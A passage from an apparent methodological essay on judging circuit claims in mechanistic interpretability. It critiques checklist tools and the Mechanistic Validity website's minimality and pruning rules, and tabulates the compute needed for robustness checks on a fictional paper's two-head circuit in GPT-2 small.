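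The item on ties is useful because trying more than one order of removal could have exposed head C. But one of the eight passes was for claiming a minimal or sparse circuit, which is not evidence of anything. The original version of the fictional paper would earn that point with its title. The list also has no item on which sense of "minimal" is meant. Lan and colleagues' formula for minimality requires only that removing any one component makes the circuit worse, which is local minimality. One toy explanation can't show how often the tool is right, and the tool checks only the description of the experiments, not whether they were sound. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

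Mechanistic Validity is a website with a more detailed set of rules for judging circuit claims. It is not a peer-reviewed standard, and its home page names no author or institution. Its taxonomy page, last updated in May 2026, lists seven levels of description, while its *Criterion V1 — Level Declaration* lists five and requires authors to use one of them word for word. The rules have no official standing, but they are worth borrowing where they make sense.

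Under Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C4 — Minimality*, authors should list every component, report the effect of ablating each one, and name any that they pruned. If they did not test whether each component could be removed, they should mark minimality as an open question. This rule is sensible for a short paper, but the page defines a minimal circuit as the smallest sufficient set. Its test covers only whether each member is individually necessary, so A and B would pass despite head C.

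The page's pruning instructions also seem to use the wrong baseline. Under them, a researcher drops a component if performance without it is no worse than with the whole circuit ablated, but the comparison should be with the intact circuit. Without A, the pair's score is 1.50, well above the 0.10 that remains without any heads, so following the instructions literally would mean dropping A.

The site's best contribution is a good example sentence about the task the fictional paper studies. It describes the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small as "a primary SVA locus" (SVA is subject–verb agreement), specifies the prompts, and notes that nobody has shown the result in other architectures. The word "a" leaves room for other components, and the limit appears next to the claim instead of several pages later. Because the sentence places a primary locus in an MLP, it also shows why it matters that the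 fictional researchers left every MLP running.

Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* recommends modest verdicts such as "causally suggestive" for most work on one model and one task. The site's *Case Study* gives that verdict to the evidence on necessity, sufficiency and specificity for the 2022 indirect-object circuit. Even the highest verdict has a stated limit. *Verdict Tier 5* gives the example of a small network that does modular addition and notes that its mechanism fails on multiplication.

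In recent years, conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where many short interpretability papers appear, have required a separate section headed "Limitations". This section does not count towards the four pages of content allowed for short papers. Authors should check the current call for papers, because the rules can change from year to year. A paper can meet this requirement and still have a title that conflicts with its stated limitations.

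### Which checks a short paper can afford

Researchers may object that these requirements are too much for a four-page paper. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should set only minimal requirements, and that researchers who can't meet one should state how uncertain their claim is as a result. This is reasonable as long as the list stays short, though their own examples of good practice run to several pages. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud goes further and proposes that researchers register a prediction in advance and test it blind on held-out models. Such a test suits a claim about a general mechanism but is excessive for a claim about two heads in one model.

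The compute needed for the fictional paper is small. The original search took 28,800 runs, where a run is one pass of one prompt through the model.

| Check | Runs |
|---|---|
| State the templates, filter, threshold and search order | 0 |
| Ablate A and B on 200 prompts with new nouns | 400 |
| Repeat on a second template | 400 |
| Repeat on two other tasks | 800 |
| Test A and B alone with values from other prompts | 400 |
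| Ablate the 121 other pairs from the same layers | 24,200 |
| Test the remaining 142 sets smaller than the pair | 28,400 |
| Test all 10,296 pairs of heads | 2,059,200 |

Every check except the one in the last row takes less work than repeating the original search twice, and the results fit in a small table and a few sentences. The last check would show whether other pairs do as well as A and B. Researchers who skip it can write "a pair" instead of "the pair", to avoid implying that no other pair does as well.

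The compute needed for these tests rises quickly with the size of the model and the number of heads in the set. With a model of several billion parameters, a researcher might test 20 random pairs instead of 121 and report the range. For a set of ten heads, a researcher can easily test every subset but can't test every smaller set in the model, so the paper could claim subset-minimality but not that the set is the smallest. Completeness takes the most compute to test, and a short paper can leave that test out if its title and abstract don't claim a full circuit.
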